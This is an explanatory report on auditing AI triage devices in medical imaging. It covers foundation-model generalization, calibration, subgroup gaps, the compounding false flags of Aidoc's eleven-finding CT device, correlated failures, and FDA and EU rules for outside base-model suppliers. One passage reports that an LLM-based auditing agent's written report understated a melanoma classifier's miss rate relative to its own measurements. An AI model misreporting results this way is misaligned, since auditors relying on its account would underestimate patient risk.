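Pretraining improved the team's own model by 4.5 points at new sites, but most of that gain also appeared at the original sites, so the drop in score from original to new sites hardly changed. Merlin, another foundation model, did no better at new sites than a model trained from scratch. CURIA had the smallest drop but the worst scores, so an auditor should ask for the score at new hospitals as well as the share of the original score retained.

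RETFound also performed worse on images from another country. When Yew and colleagues trained it on 400 or fewer Singaporean images to detect high blood pressure, its AUC was 0.730–0.740 on another Singaporean study and 0.599–0.622 on UK Biobank, a large British health study. The narrow networks scored 0.653–0.720 and 0.557–0.612, respectively. RETFound's drop between the two studies was larger than its lead over the narrow networks in either.

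Published accounts differ on whether UK Biobank was new to RETFound. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a critical review, says that the pretraining images came from that biobank. Yew's team instead lists the sources as Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and EyePACS, a public collection. The team's list is more likely to be right because two of its members helped develop RETFound.

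Ji and colleagues found small but consistent differences between the models in the Swedish archives. In the larger of their two patient groups, the foundation models detected more cancers than the narrow model in 13 of 14 regions, though mostly with more false alarms. The narrow model agreed best with the reference pathologist's grades in seven of the 14 regions and came second in the rest. Part of this pattern may come from the operating point, since the foundation models seem more likely to give a positive result.

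A hospital may benefit more from local data than from a broader base model. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that continued pretraining on as few as 30,000 X-rays from one center could produce a better model for that center than the publicly released foundation models.

Most studies don't test at new hospitals. Phuntsho and colleagues counted 322 formally published studies that compared ways to adapt a foundation model under controlled conditions, and 97 of them included a suitable external test. They found no consistently best method among freezing the weights, training a small add-on and fine-tuning the whole model.

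### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that findings it rates at 80% are correct 80% of the time. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group the predictions by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was correct. Suppose a model is 90% confident about 600 scans and gets 540 (90%) right, so there is no gap. It is 80% confident about another 400 but gets 280 (70%) right, a gap of 10 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of scans in each group, is four percentage points.

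A model can be accurate without being well calibrated. The prostate model separated cancer from benign tissue with an AUC of 0.98–0.99 on the Swedish slides, but Ji and colleagues found that it systematically overestimated the probability of cancer. They point out that this doesn't affect its grades, which don't depend on a probability threshold. A triage device does use a threshold, so if its scores are higher at a new hospital, it will raise more false alarms there.

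*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 420 models trained on eight tasks. Four of the tasks were medical: breast density, chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease and tumors on tissue slides. Fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on familiar data and after a change of scanner, population or staining. Averaging several networks also improved calibration. But most of the foundation models were general-purpose ones trained on everyday images, so the result is weaker evidence about medical pretraining.

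*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) seems to contradict this. In its experiments, convolutional networks such as ResNet were more accurate and better calibrated across four medical datasets. The baselines may explain the difference, because the ResNet in that study started from ImageNet weights, while the narrow networks in Roschewitz's study started from random ones. Both results fit the view that some pretraining improves calibration, but neither shows that a medical foundation model is better calibrated than a good ImageNet network.

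Vendors can correct calibration after training, for example by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out cases, but the correction may not hold on data from elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranks seven correction methods on eight models that handle both images and text. For retinal images, the ranking on familiar data was mostly unrelated to the ranking on data from elsewhere, or even reversed. Roschewitz's team also found that methods that improve calibration on new data often worsen it on familiar data. An auditor therefore needs calibration results from the hospital that will use the device, whichever kind of model it contains.

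### Gaps between patient groups

Few studies directly compare the two kinds of model on fairness across patient groups. In one that did, Glocker and colleagues found larger gaps between groups with Google's chest X-ray model than with a conventional network. Harsy's team covered 108 tasks but did not formally check for differences between patient groups.

Separate studies find that both kinds of model perform unevenly across patient groups, and that age is a weak point for both. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a narrow network, DenseNet-161, on three chest X-ray collections. The network did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in all three, and better on men than on women. In one collection, it wrongly flagged 90% of the patients over 65 who had no disease (a specificity of 10%). *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest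 X-rays* (2025) tests six foundation models trained on images and text, and finds larger performance gaps by age than by sex or race.

Raising accuracy doesn't reliably close these gaps. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), researchers pretrained a chest X-ray model on artificial images. On one public dataset, accuracy rose for seven of eight groups defined by sex and race, with no significant change for Asian women. The gap in AUC between groups was 0.149 before and 0.149 after. (By age and sex, the gap did shrink on most datasets.)

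Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, kept one base model frozen and attached three different classifiers. The most accurate classifier also carried the most information about patients' race, but its gaps in performance between patient groups weren't consistently smaller or larger. Features from the early layers carried the least information about race and gave the largest gaps. To find out whether some patients get worse results, an auditor therefore has to measure those results directly rather than infer them from how much information about race the model carries.

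### Changes of scanner and image quality

Foundation models can perform differently across scanner makers when one manufacturer dominates the pretraining data. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a brain MRI model performed fairly evenly across age, sex and race, but showed notable differences between scanner makers on two common types of scan. Most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines. The developers attribute the gaps to "realistic sources of distributional heterogeneity rather than systematic model failure", but this explanation would probably not reassure a hospital that uses another maker's scanner.

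For prostate slides, the narrow model has the better record. Mulliqi and colleagues found that its results varied less from one slide scanner to another. Ji and colleagues then tested the effect of slide age, which few others have studied. Their samples dated from 1998 to 2015, and stains fade and tissue degrades over time. On a scale of agreement with the reference pathologist, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the narrow model scored 0.83 on the oldest slides and 0.87 on the newest. The two foundation models did about as well on recent slides but got steadily worse on older ones.

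All the slides went through the same model of scanner, so the change must come from the slides themselves. The team suggests that training the whole network on prostate slides taught it to ignore signs of aging. If so, the problem may come from freezing the model's weights rather than from foundation models in general.

### Equal scores, different failures

The prostate models show why an auditor should check more than the average result. An auditor who tested them only on slides from 2012 to 2015 would have called them equivalent.

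D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. Many networks usually fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the images. Suppose every fracture in a training set shows both a break in the bone and swelling around it. One network may rely on the break and another on the swelling. Both will pass a test on similar scans, but they will give different answers for an old fracture whose swelling has gone.

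A vendor that retrains a device on the same data could therefore get the same test score but different behavior on unusual scans. Repeating the training can show how large this effect is. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) repeated it ten times for each of its chest X-ray experiments. Another remedy is to combine several networks, as the prostate team did by taking a vote among ten. With a frozen base model, less of the network changes between runs, so repeated runs probably agree more, but they would also share any flaw in the base model.

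An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the model works badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification, also in 2020. The chest-tube results from Li and colleagues are a good example. Combining their sensitivities with the number of small pneumothoraces in each group gives approximate counts:

| Small pneumothoraces found | All 595 | 457 with a chest tube | 138 without |
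|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, fine-tuned foundation model | 483 (81%) | 431 (94%) | 52 (38%) |
| SegFormer, trained from scratch | 480 (81%) | 416 (91%) | 64 (46%) |

Overall, the two models performed almost equally, but SegFormer found 12 more cases among patients without a tube, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis. That difference could be due to chance, and both models did badly in this group. If a vendor reported only the overall 81%, the figure would be accurate for either model, but a hospital wouldn't know that the model misses most cases in patients without a tube.

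### Automated searches for failures

Checking every plausible weakness by hand takes time and expertise. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated this work with ModelAuditor, a tool built around a large language model. The user supplies a trained model and some sample images, and answers questions about where the model will run. The tool uses a debate between two copies of the language model to choose performance measures and the image changes to simulate, such as dimmer lighting, blur or a different zoom. It then alters the images, runs the medical model on them hundreds of times and produces a report. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents.

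In one trial, Kuhn and Buettner told the tool that a prize-winning melanoma classifier would read smartphone photographs from rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity from 59% to 47%. It also did worse when the spot was not centered and slightly enlarged, and it was overconfident, with a calibration error of 11 percentage points. They then tried the classifier on real photographs with uneven lighting and poor framing, and its AUC fell by more than 15%. The drop generally supports the tool's predictions, but those photographs differed from the training images in so many ways that the test can't confirm each predicted cause.

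The written report was less reliable than the measurements. According to the report, the classifier "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but its measured sensitivity was 47%, so it missed more than half. Even under the original lighting, it missed four in ten. An auditor who read only the report would have underestimated how many melanomas the classifier missed.

The tool also suggests how to retrain a model. Following these suggestions recovered 15–25% of the performance lost on new data, so a model whose score had fallen from 90 to 80 would rise to about 82. The improvement is modest, but the standard methods that Kuhn and Buettner tested did worse.

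This kind of search needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it should work equally well on narrow models and adapted foundation models, including those whose pretraining data are secret. A hospital could use it on a device that sends only alerts, although it couldn't measure calibration without the underlying scores. But the tool can only alter the images it has, for example by making an X-ray darker or blurrier. Such changes would not have revealed that the pneumothorax models depended on chest tubes, because finding that required someone to record which patients had them.

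## Testing one model for many findings

A device that looks for eleven diseases needs a separate set of results for each, and it can be wrong about any of them on the same scan. Aidoc's K252970, which the FDA cleared on 7 January 2026, is a good public example because Aidoc published results for every finding and was open about the foundation model behind the device. The device reads CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis and sends an alert, with a preview image, for each finding it suspects.

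### Eleven studies in one file

According to the summary the FDA released, Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans, about half of which showed it. The resulting 3,080 readings came from only 1,769 different scans, collected at six US sites, so many scans counted toward more than one finding. For example, a scan with appendicitis could also serve as a negative case for kidney stones. Aidoc's goals for each finding were an AUC above 0.95, 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

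| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 99.5% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Intestinal ischemia or gas in the bowel wall | 98.8% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 98.6% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 97.4% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 99.6% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
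| Spleen injury | 100% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 99.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 98.9% | 96.5% | 96.4% |

All eleven passed. Small bowel obstruction came closest to failing, with the lower end of its AUC's confidence interval at 95.2%. Aidoc doesn't report how severe the positive cases were, so it is hard to tell how much of the near-perfect result for the spleen is due to obvious injuries.

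Requiring a device to pass on every finding makes the test stricter. A device with a 90% chance of passing each of eleven independent tests would pass them all only 31% of the time. But a vendor can improve its odds by dropping a weak finding from the claim before submission, and outsiders wouldn't know. When eleven sensitivities are estimated, there is roughly a 43% chance that at least one true value lies outside its 95% confidence interval.

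### How false flags add up

Aidoc's chief executive said while the FDA was reviewing the device that "accuracy that works for one finding won't hold for many," and the published specificities show why.

A scan with none of the eleven findings gives the device eleven chances to raise a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false flag at all is the product of the specificities:

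0.985 × 0.957 × 0.978 × 0.963 × 0.969 × 0.960 × 0.993 × 0.986 × 0.986 × 0.993 × 0.964 = 0.763

About 24% of such scans would therefore get at least one false flag, even though no single finding has a false-flag rate above 4.3%.

The errors are probably not independent, but this can't raise the figure much. If no scan got more than one false flag, the figure would be the sum of the eleven rates, 26.6%. If the false flags overlapped as much as possible, they would all fall on the scans wrongly flagged for an abscess, and the figure would be 4.3%. Unusual anatomy or old surgery may well set off several alerts on one scan, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 24%.

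If 100 of 1,000 scans show one of the eleven findings, the device would correctly flag about 97 of them. If its errors are independent, it would also flag about 213 of the other 900, so roughly two in three flagged scans would have none of the findings.

This estimate is rough. It is based on just 36 false flags among 1,496 negative readings, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 17% to 30%. It applies only to the default thresholds. Aidoc also selected the negative scans, so they may be easier or harder than a hospital's usual ones. The company could have avoided the guesswork by counting how many scans with no findings received any flag, but it publishes no such figure. (Radiologists would have had to check each of those scans for all eleven findings, which they may not have done.)

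A model's specificity can depend heavily on which negative scans it is tested on. In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models detected bowel injury on CT scans of trauma patients. In patients with no abdominal disease or injury, specificity was 84–100%. In patients with an intact bowel but an injured liver, spleen or kidney, it was 50–51 percentage points lower for the two foundation models and 12–41 points lower for the three narrow ones. The foundation models seemed to detect an abnormality without identifying the affected organ.

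That comparison disadvantages foundation models, because one had no training on the task and the other had only a simple classifier on top of frozen weights. The narrow model with the smallest drop also found only 17 of the 42 bowel injuries, and a model that flags few scans will produce few false positives. For an audit, the vendor should report specificity separately for healthy patients and for patients with a similar disease. Aidoc lists the kinds of disease among its negative cases, such as trauma and cancer, but not how many scans had each or how the device performed on them.

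False flags matter in triage because they push other patients back in the queue. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA simulated a reading queue with several devices. In one scenario, devices flagged blocked brain arteries and one type of brain bleed, but no device covered a second type of bleed. Patients with the uncovered bleed waited significantly longer than they would have without AI. This is an argument for broad claims, since a device that covers more of the urgent diseases leaves fewer of them at the back of the queue. But broad coverage also means that someone has to decide whether a suspected pelvic fracture should be read before suspected intestinal ischemia.

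### The claim of far fewer false alerts

Aidoc advertises "roughly an order-of-magnitude reduction in false alerts". Its product page, *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, compares the device with "prior generation point solutions", meaning products for a single condition. Its press release compares the device with "best-in-class" products of that kind, a much stronger claim. Neither text names the other products or gives their false-alert rates. The release's footnotes, which Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026) reprints, cite only K252970 and the device's Breakthrough designation. The K252970 summary doesn't compare the device's false alerts with those of any other product.

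The published figures don't support a tenfold reduction in false flags at the default settings. Aidoc's device has an average false-flag rate of 2.4% per finding. Ten times that is 24%, or a specificity of 76%, which is below the 80% goal that Aidoc and others set for triage devices. Mastrianni and colleagues collected results for 24 cleared devices and found an average specificity of 91.4% for blocked brain arteries and 93.4% for brain bleeds. Aidoc's false-flag rate is about a third of those devices' rates. That is an improvement if the tests were equally hard, which is uncertain because they covered different diseases.

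A stricter threshold might explain the claim. Aidoc offers four other operating points for each finding, and averaging the results across the eleven findings gives:

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Finding-free scans with a false flag, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 92.8% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 99.7% | 3.5% |

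At the most specific setting, the false-flag rate is low enough for a tenfold reduction, but the device misses 7.9% of positive cases instead of 2.9%. The 3.5% figure is probably too optimistic. Seven of the eleven findings had no false flags at this setting, but with about 140 negative scans, that result is compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to 2.6% for each finding.

Aidoc also advertises a sensitivity of "up to 98.5%" and a specificity of "up to 99.7%". These figures match the averages at opposite ends of the table, so a hospital can't have both at once.

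### Where the patients run out

With 280 scans per finding, Aidoc could estimate the overall results fairly well. But an auditor checking sensitivity in women, or on one make of scanner, has far fewer cases.

Kidney injury is the clearest example. Of the 136 positive patients whose sex Aidoc knew, 36 were women. Even if the device caught all 36, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in women would have a lower bound of 90.3%. The device missed two kidney injuries in total, but Aidoc doesn't report which patients had them. If both were women, sensitivity in women would be 94.4% with a lower bound of about 81%, barely above the goal.

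Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. About a quarter of the kidney-injury scans came from Canon machines, so perhaps eight of the 36 women were scanned on one. Even if the model were right on all eight, the 95% confidence interval would extend down to 63%.

To get a lower bound of 95% on sensitivity with no misses, a vendor needs 72 positive cases. Testing eleven findings in both sexes therefore takes 1,584, which is the number of positive readings in Aidoc's study. The study would have been just large enough if the cases had been split evenly between men and women and the device had missed none. Testing the findings on four scanner makers instead of two sexes would take twice as many.

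A broad device does have the advantage that an auditor can combine its results across findings. The eleven findings together include 703 positive readings from women, enough to clearly show a weakness that affects women across all the findings, although some readings come from the same scan and so aren't independent. An auditor could run the same check for each scanner maker. Combining results would miss a problem limited to kidney injuries in women, but it is an easy way to test for a weakness that a shared base model might spread to every finding. Aidoc must have the numbers for this check but doesn't publish them.

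### Eleven narrow devices instead

False flags would accumulate in the same way if a hospital bought eleven narrow devices instead. If each device matched the specificity of Aidoc's device for the same finding, 24% of finding-free scans would again get at least one false flag. If each had only 93.4% specificity, the average for the cleared brain-bleed devices, about 53% of those scans would. Each vendor would also need to test its device on enough women with the finding it detects, such as a kidney injury.

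The hospital would also have to connect eleven products to its image archive, manage eleven update schedules, and possibly get support from eleven vendors. It might need more than one product for the same disease. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluates two Aidoc algorithms for blood clots in the lungs, one for scans ordered to look for clots and another for routine scans.

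Narrow devices are easier to retest and replace. A vendor that retrains an appendicitis device only has to retest it for appendicitis, while changing a shared model may alter its behavior on every finding. A hospital can also replace one bad narrow device and keep the others.

Eleven separate clearance files would not show the 24%, because each would report only the specificity for one finding. A single file at least lists all the specificities together, so a reader can multiply them.

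### When one model fails on several findings

The best argument for separate devices is that they are less likely to fail together. Aidoc's device misses about 0.7% of spleen injuries and 1.4% of both liver and kidney injuries. Among patients with all three injuries, it would miss all three in about one in 700,000 if the misses were independent. If the misses overlapped completely, because the model failed on the same blurred scans each time, it would miss all three in up to one in 140. The overlap makes no difference for a patient with only one injury.

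Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of patients wrongly moved up the queue, because the false flags fall on the same scans. But they also make a patient with several injuries more likely to go unflagged, because the model tends to miss those injuries together.

There is good evidence that models built on the same base model make similar mistakes on the same task. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, froze eleven pretrained image models and trained several small networks on each to outline polyps, brain tumors and other structures. They compared the networks' scores image by image. Across five tasks, scores correlated at 0.87–0.96 for pairs of networks on the same or a closely related base model, and at 0.23–0.68 for other pairs. But each comparison involved one task, so the study doesn't show that a model that misses a spleen injury will also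 miss a kidney injury.

The most direct test of one model on different tasks comes from outside medicine, in *UniSTEM* (2026), which describes a model for electron microscopy. For one pair of tasks, errors on the same image were almost uncorrelated (−0.003 across 3,904 samples). For another pair, failure rates rose and fell together across imaging conditions, with a correlation of 0.80, though this was based on only eight image groups. If medical models behave similarly, the main danger may be a new scanner or scan setting that makes the model less accurate on several findings at once, rather than one difficult patient.

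Separate models aren't fully independent either. Choi and colleagues estimated that four models built on different base models were equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones, depending on the task. *CANDOR* (2026) reports that the hard cases for different base models overlapped more than chance would predict in 655 of 660 comparisons on chest images. Some scans are simply difficult, and models may share training images or mistaken labels. Commercial products may share infrastructure. For example, Aidoc's two lung-clot algorithms send images through the same private cloud, so an outage could stop both.

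Separate clearances are an even weaker safeguard if the devices share a base model. All of Aidoc's models will move to a single base model, CARE, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures $150M to accelerate clinical-grade CARE*.

Aidoc could measure part of this risk from its existing study by reporting how many scans had two or more of the findings and how many of those received no flag.

### Seven findings, or more than a hundred

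In November 2025, a few weeks before Aidoc's clearance, the FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage, which flags seven findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI, designed the test differently. According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA record, it scored all seven findings on one set of 675 scans from 12 US sites. Each finding therefore had fewer positive cases than in Aidoc's study but many more negative ones. The effect is clear for diverticulitis, which both devices cover:

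| Diverticulitis | Positive scans | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Negative scans | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | 146 | 98.6% (95.1–99.8%) | 134 | 98.5% (94.7–99.8%) |
| a2z | 76 | 97.4% (90.9–99.3%) | 599 | 96.8% (95.1–98.0%) |

The a2z design suits a device with many findings because it shows how the software handles a realistic mix of diseases and would make a scan-level false-flag rate easy to calculate, though the company doesn't publish one. At the "balanced" settings (or the only published setting, for a swollen kidney), about 29% of finding-free scans would get at least one false flag if errors were independent. The rate could range from 11.4% to 33.3%, depending on how much the errors overlap. The 29% estimate is higher than Aidoc's 24% despite the shorter list, mainly because the specificity for free air in the abdomen is only 88.6%. The company reports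 no clinically significant loss of performance on scans with several findings, but it gives no numbers.

The predicate for a2z-Unified-Triage was a head-CT device from the Australian company Annalise that flags four types of brain bleed. Outside the United States, Annalise sells software for head CT and chest X-rays that covers more than 100 findings. At that scale, a specificity of 99% for each finding would put a false flag on 63% of finding-free scans if errors were independent. Keeping that share at 24% would require a specificity of about 99.7% for each finding. A vendor would need about 1,400 negative scans with no false flags to demonstrate that specificity for one finding. The same scans could be used for many findings, but collecting enough positive cases of a hundred diseases, some of them rare, would be much harder.

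False entries do less harm if the software only lists findings for a radiologist who is already reading the scan. They take some of the radiologist's attention but don't delay anyone else. But in the United States, a device that lists findings can face stricter rules than one that sends alerts.

### Broad claims and broad pretraining

Two devices help separate the effects of claiming to detect many findings from the effects of broad pretraining. Aidoc's CARE1 rib-fracture device has broad pretraining but covers only one finding, so it has one chance per scan to raise a false flag. The a2z device has seven chances, although its maker has never confirmed that it uses a foundation model. False flags therefore accumulate, and subgroups run short of patients, because of the number of findings claimed.

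When one model tests for many findings, it can fail on several of them at once. A network trained from scratch on eleven labelled diseases would carry the same risk. Broad pretraining can extend the risk across many separately cleared devices built on the same base model, and it makes the cause of a failure harder to trace.

Pretraining may even make broad claims easier to meet. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* compares searching for 13 types of lesion together with searching for each separately. On a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, the foundation model rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.740, when it searched for all of them together, while two conventional networks did worse. (On scans from outside sources, the foundation model did better with separate searches.)

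A hospital that gets too many false flags would gain more from using the device for fewer findings than from changing the pretraining. If it could switch on only Aidoc's spleen, liver and kidney alerts, about 3.5% of scans with none of those injuries would get a false flag at the default settings, with the same base model. It is unclear whether Aidoc allows this. The a2z device may not, since under its clearance the seven findings are "intended to be used together as one device".

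## Base models from outside suppliers, and changes after clearance

Aidoc built both its base model and the devices that use it, so the FDA can ask the company that applied for clearance any question about pretraining. A device maker that gets its base model from an outside supplier may not know the answers, and the supplier may later change the model for reasons of its own.

### Four ways to get a base model

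| Source of the base model | What the device maker receives | Who can change it | What the FDA can learn about pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in-house, like Aidoc's CARE1 | Weights, training data and records | The device maker | Anything the device maker recorded |
| Licensed from a supplier, such as HOPPR | Whatever the contract provides | The supplier, usually by offering a new version | What the supplier agrees to share |
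| Downloaded with open weights, like CT-FM | Weights and public documents | The device maker, in its own copy | What the developers published |
| Reached over a network | Only the output for each scan | The owner, perhaps without notice | What the owner agrees to share |

HOPPR, an American company, supplies medical-imaging foundation models for other companies to adapt. It matters a great deal whether the contract with such a supplier covers training data and notice of changes.

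Open weights give the device maker a copy that nobody else can alter, but they don't necessarily come with a list of the training scans. CT-FM's developers pretrained it on 148,000 scans from a public archive, so an auditor could in principle check whether a test scan was among them.

A device maker has the least control over a base model when it accesses the model over a network. Suppose the maker sends each scan to a supplier's base model, gets back a list of numbers and feeds them to its own small classifier, which has learned that a high value in the 47th position suggests a fracture. If the supplier retrains the base model, the 47th number may reflect something else, but the classifier will still treat it as a sign of fracture. The device would then behave differently even though its maker had changed nothing.

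A device maker can guard against this by paying for access to a fixed version, or by sending the same stored scans every night and comparing the answers. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether such a nightly test would be enough. It should work well for an image model with frozen weights, since the same scan should produce almost the same numbers each time. A handful of scans would be enough to detect a change, but not to tell whether it did any harm. Models that write text are harder to check because their answers can vary from one run to the next.

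### Software rules and training data

Device makers have long used software from outside suppliers, such as operating systems and code libraries, and regulators have rules for it. In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, the FDA asks device makers to identify each component and its version, explain what it does, show that it works, and describe how they will keep track of it. For higher-risk uses, the agency also wants assurance about how the supplier developed the component and a plan in case the supplier stops supporting it.

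IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP) for components developed for general use and older software without adequate development records. The device maker must state what it needs the component to do, record its name, manufacturer and version, and review the supplier's published list of known faults. A downloaded base model fits this category fairly well, except that suppliers rarely publish fault lists for base models. Unlike a bug in a code library, which usually has a description and a fix, a shortcut in a base model may stay hidden until someone collects the right cases to expose it.

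A software bill of materials lists all the components in a product. Since 2023, US law has required one for medical devices that can connect to the internet, mainly so that hospitals and manufacturers can quickly find which products contain a component with a newly discovered security flaw. Each entry usually gives the component's name, supplier, version and dependencies. It's unclear whether a file of model weights counts as a component, so a vendor might list the library that runs the network but leave out the network itself.

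None of these tools requires a record of training data. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets, but the FDA doesn't require vendors to fill them in. The gap is understandable because the rules were written for ordinary software, where an inspector can find the cause of a fault in the code. An inspector could read all the code that runs CARE1 and still not know which hospitals its training scans came from.

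The most useful existing rule may be the purchasing requirement in ISO 13485, an international standard that the FDA's quality-system regulation has incorporated since February 2026. It requires device makers to evaluate their suppliers and, where applicable, get a written agreement that the supplier will notify them of relevant changes before making them. A small device maker may find it hard to get such an agreement from a large technology company.

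In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks about pretraining data, but a device maker that gets its base model from an outside supplier could answer with whatever the supplier was willing to disclose.

### A confidential file at the FDA

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA suggested a way around this. A supplier could voluntarily submit a "Foundation Model Device Master File", which the agency would keep confidential. With the supplier's permission, any device maker could refer to the file in its own submission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compared this to the way a gel capsule manufacturer can tell the FDA how it makes its capsules without telling the drug companies that use them.

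According to Innolitics, the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for subgroups of patients. It could also include the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that filing it would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. This makes sense because two companies can build a good device and a bad one from the same base model, depending on their labels, thresholds and claims.

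A master file could help most with leakage, because an FDA reviewer could compare the supplier's pretraining data with the device maker's test data. The file would have to name the datasets or hospitals, since a phrase like "diverse clinical sources" would be too vague for that comparison. A master file would also save work when several device makers use the same model, because the supplier would only have to describe the model once.

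Because the file is confidential, the device maker may learn only that there is a problem if a reviewer finds a serious one, and hospitals would learn nothing from the file. A file could also sit unread for years. The FDA ordinarily reviews drug master files only when a company refers to them in an application, according to LexBlog, and the device program works in much the same way.

The master file program for devices already exists, so a supplier of CT base models could probably submit a file today, even though the discussion paper is about generative AI and a triage device is not generative. Innolitics reports that FDA staff suggested a master file in 2024 for a model that was to be a component of another company's device.

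Suppliers might not take part. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices are a small market for a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers, and promising to announce every update or keep old versions running could cost more than that market is worth. A written list of known failures might also hurt the company in a lawsuit. HOPPR and similar specialists have a much stronger reason to take part, because device makers are their customers. Innolitics thinks such files could become a selling point.

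A compulsory file would deal with the incentive problem but might exclude some of the best-documented models. If a university team releases a model with open weights and then moves on to other work, there may be nobody left to submit the file or answer the FDA's questions.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is persuasive when one company makes everything, but a device maker that uses an outside base model may know little more about the model's training than the hospital does. Making the device maker responsible would achieve little unless it also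 had access to the supplier's records.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include foundation-model providers, wants the FDA to test performance on specific tasks and for specific intended uses, and to develop its standards with industry. This would put the emphasis on the finished device rather than the base model. The FDA's approach was already in dispute in 2025. In *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the device lobby AdvaMed argues that the FDA's existing powers are sufficient, while the American College of Radiology argues that the agency's pathways need updating.

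The ideas in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not settled, and the agency leaves open whether they fit within its legal powers. Lenz (2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) thinks the FDA could carry out most of the premarket suggestions under existing processes but might need new powers to monitor devices after sale.

### What European law adds

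A company that sells imaging AI in the European Union must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organization called a notified body must assess it. The regulation requires the manufacturer to develop and validate software according to the state of the art, but has no specific rules about training data. Notified bodies may audit a manufacturer's suppliers where appropriate, which could in principle include the supplier of a base model.

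The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device that a notified body must assess. Providers of high-risk systems must document the source and labelling of their training data, check the data for biases and gaps, and ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. The act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Pretraining fits those parameters, so on a plain reading these duties also cover pretraining data. A company using a licensed base model would probably need the supplier's help to comply.

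The act partly addresses this problem. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers to give downstream companies documentation that includes the type and origin of the training data. But a CT base model may not count as general-purpose. As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that turns scans into lists of numbers does not meet the second condition. If a company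 licensed a base model like CARE1 to others, the duty to make a written agreement would therefore matter more than the rules for general-purpose models. A model with open weights, like CT-FM, might be subject to neither.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The act as adopted applies them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, to August 2028, and a month later it proposed that the high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. Companies should check the current text of the act before planning around either date. As of December 2026, European auditors can still rely on the Medical Device Regulation for a triage device, but it has the same gap on training data as the American software rules.

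### Planning changes in advance

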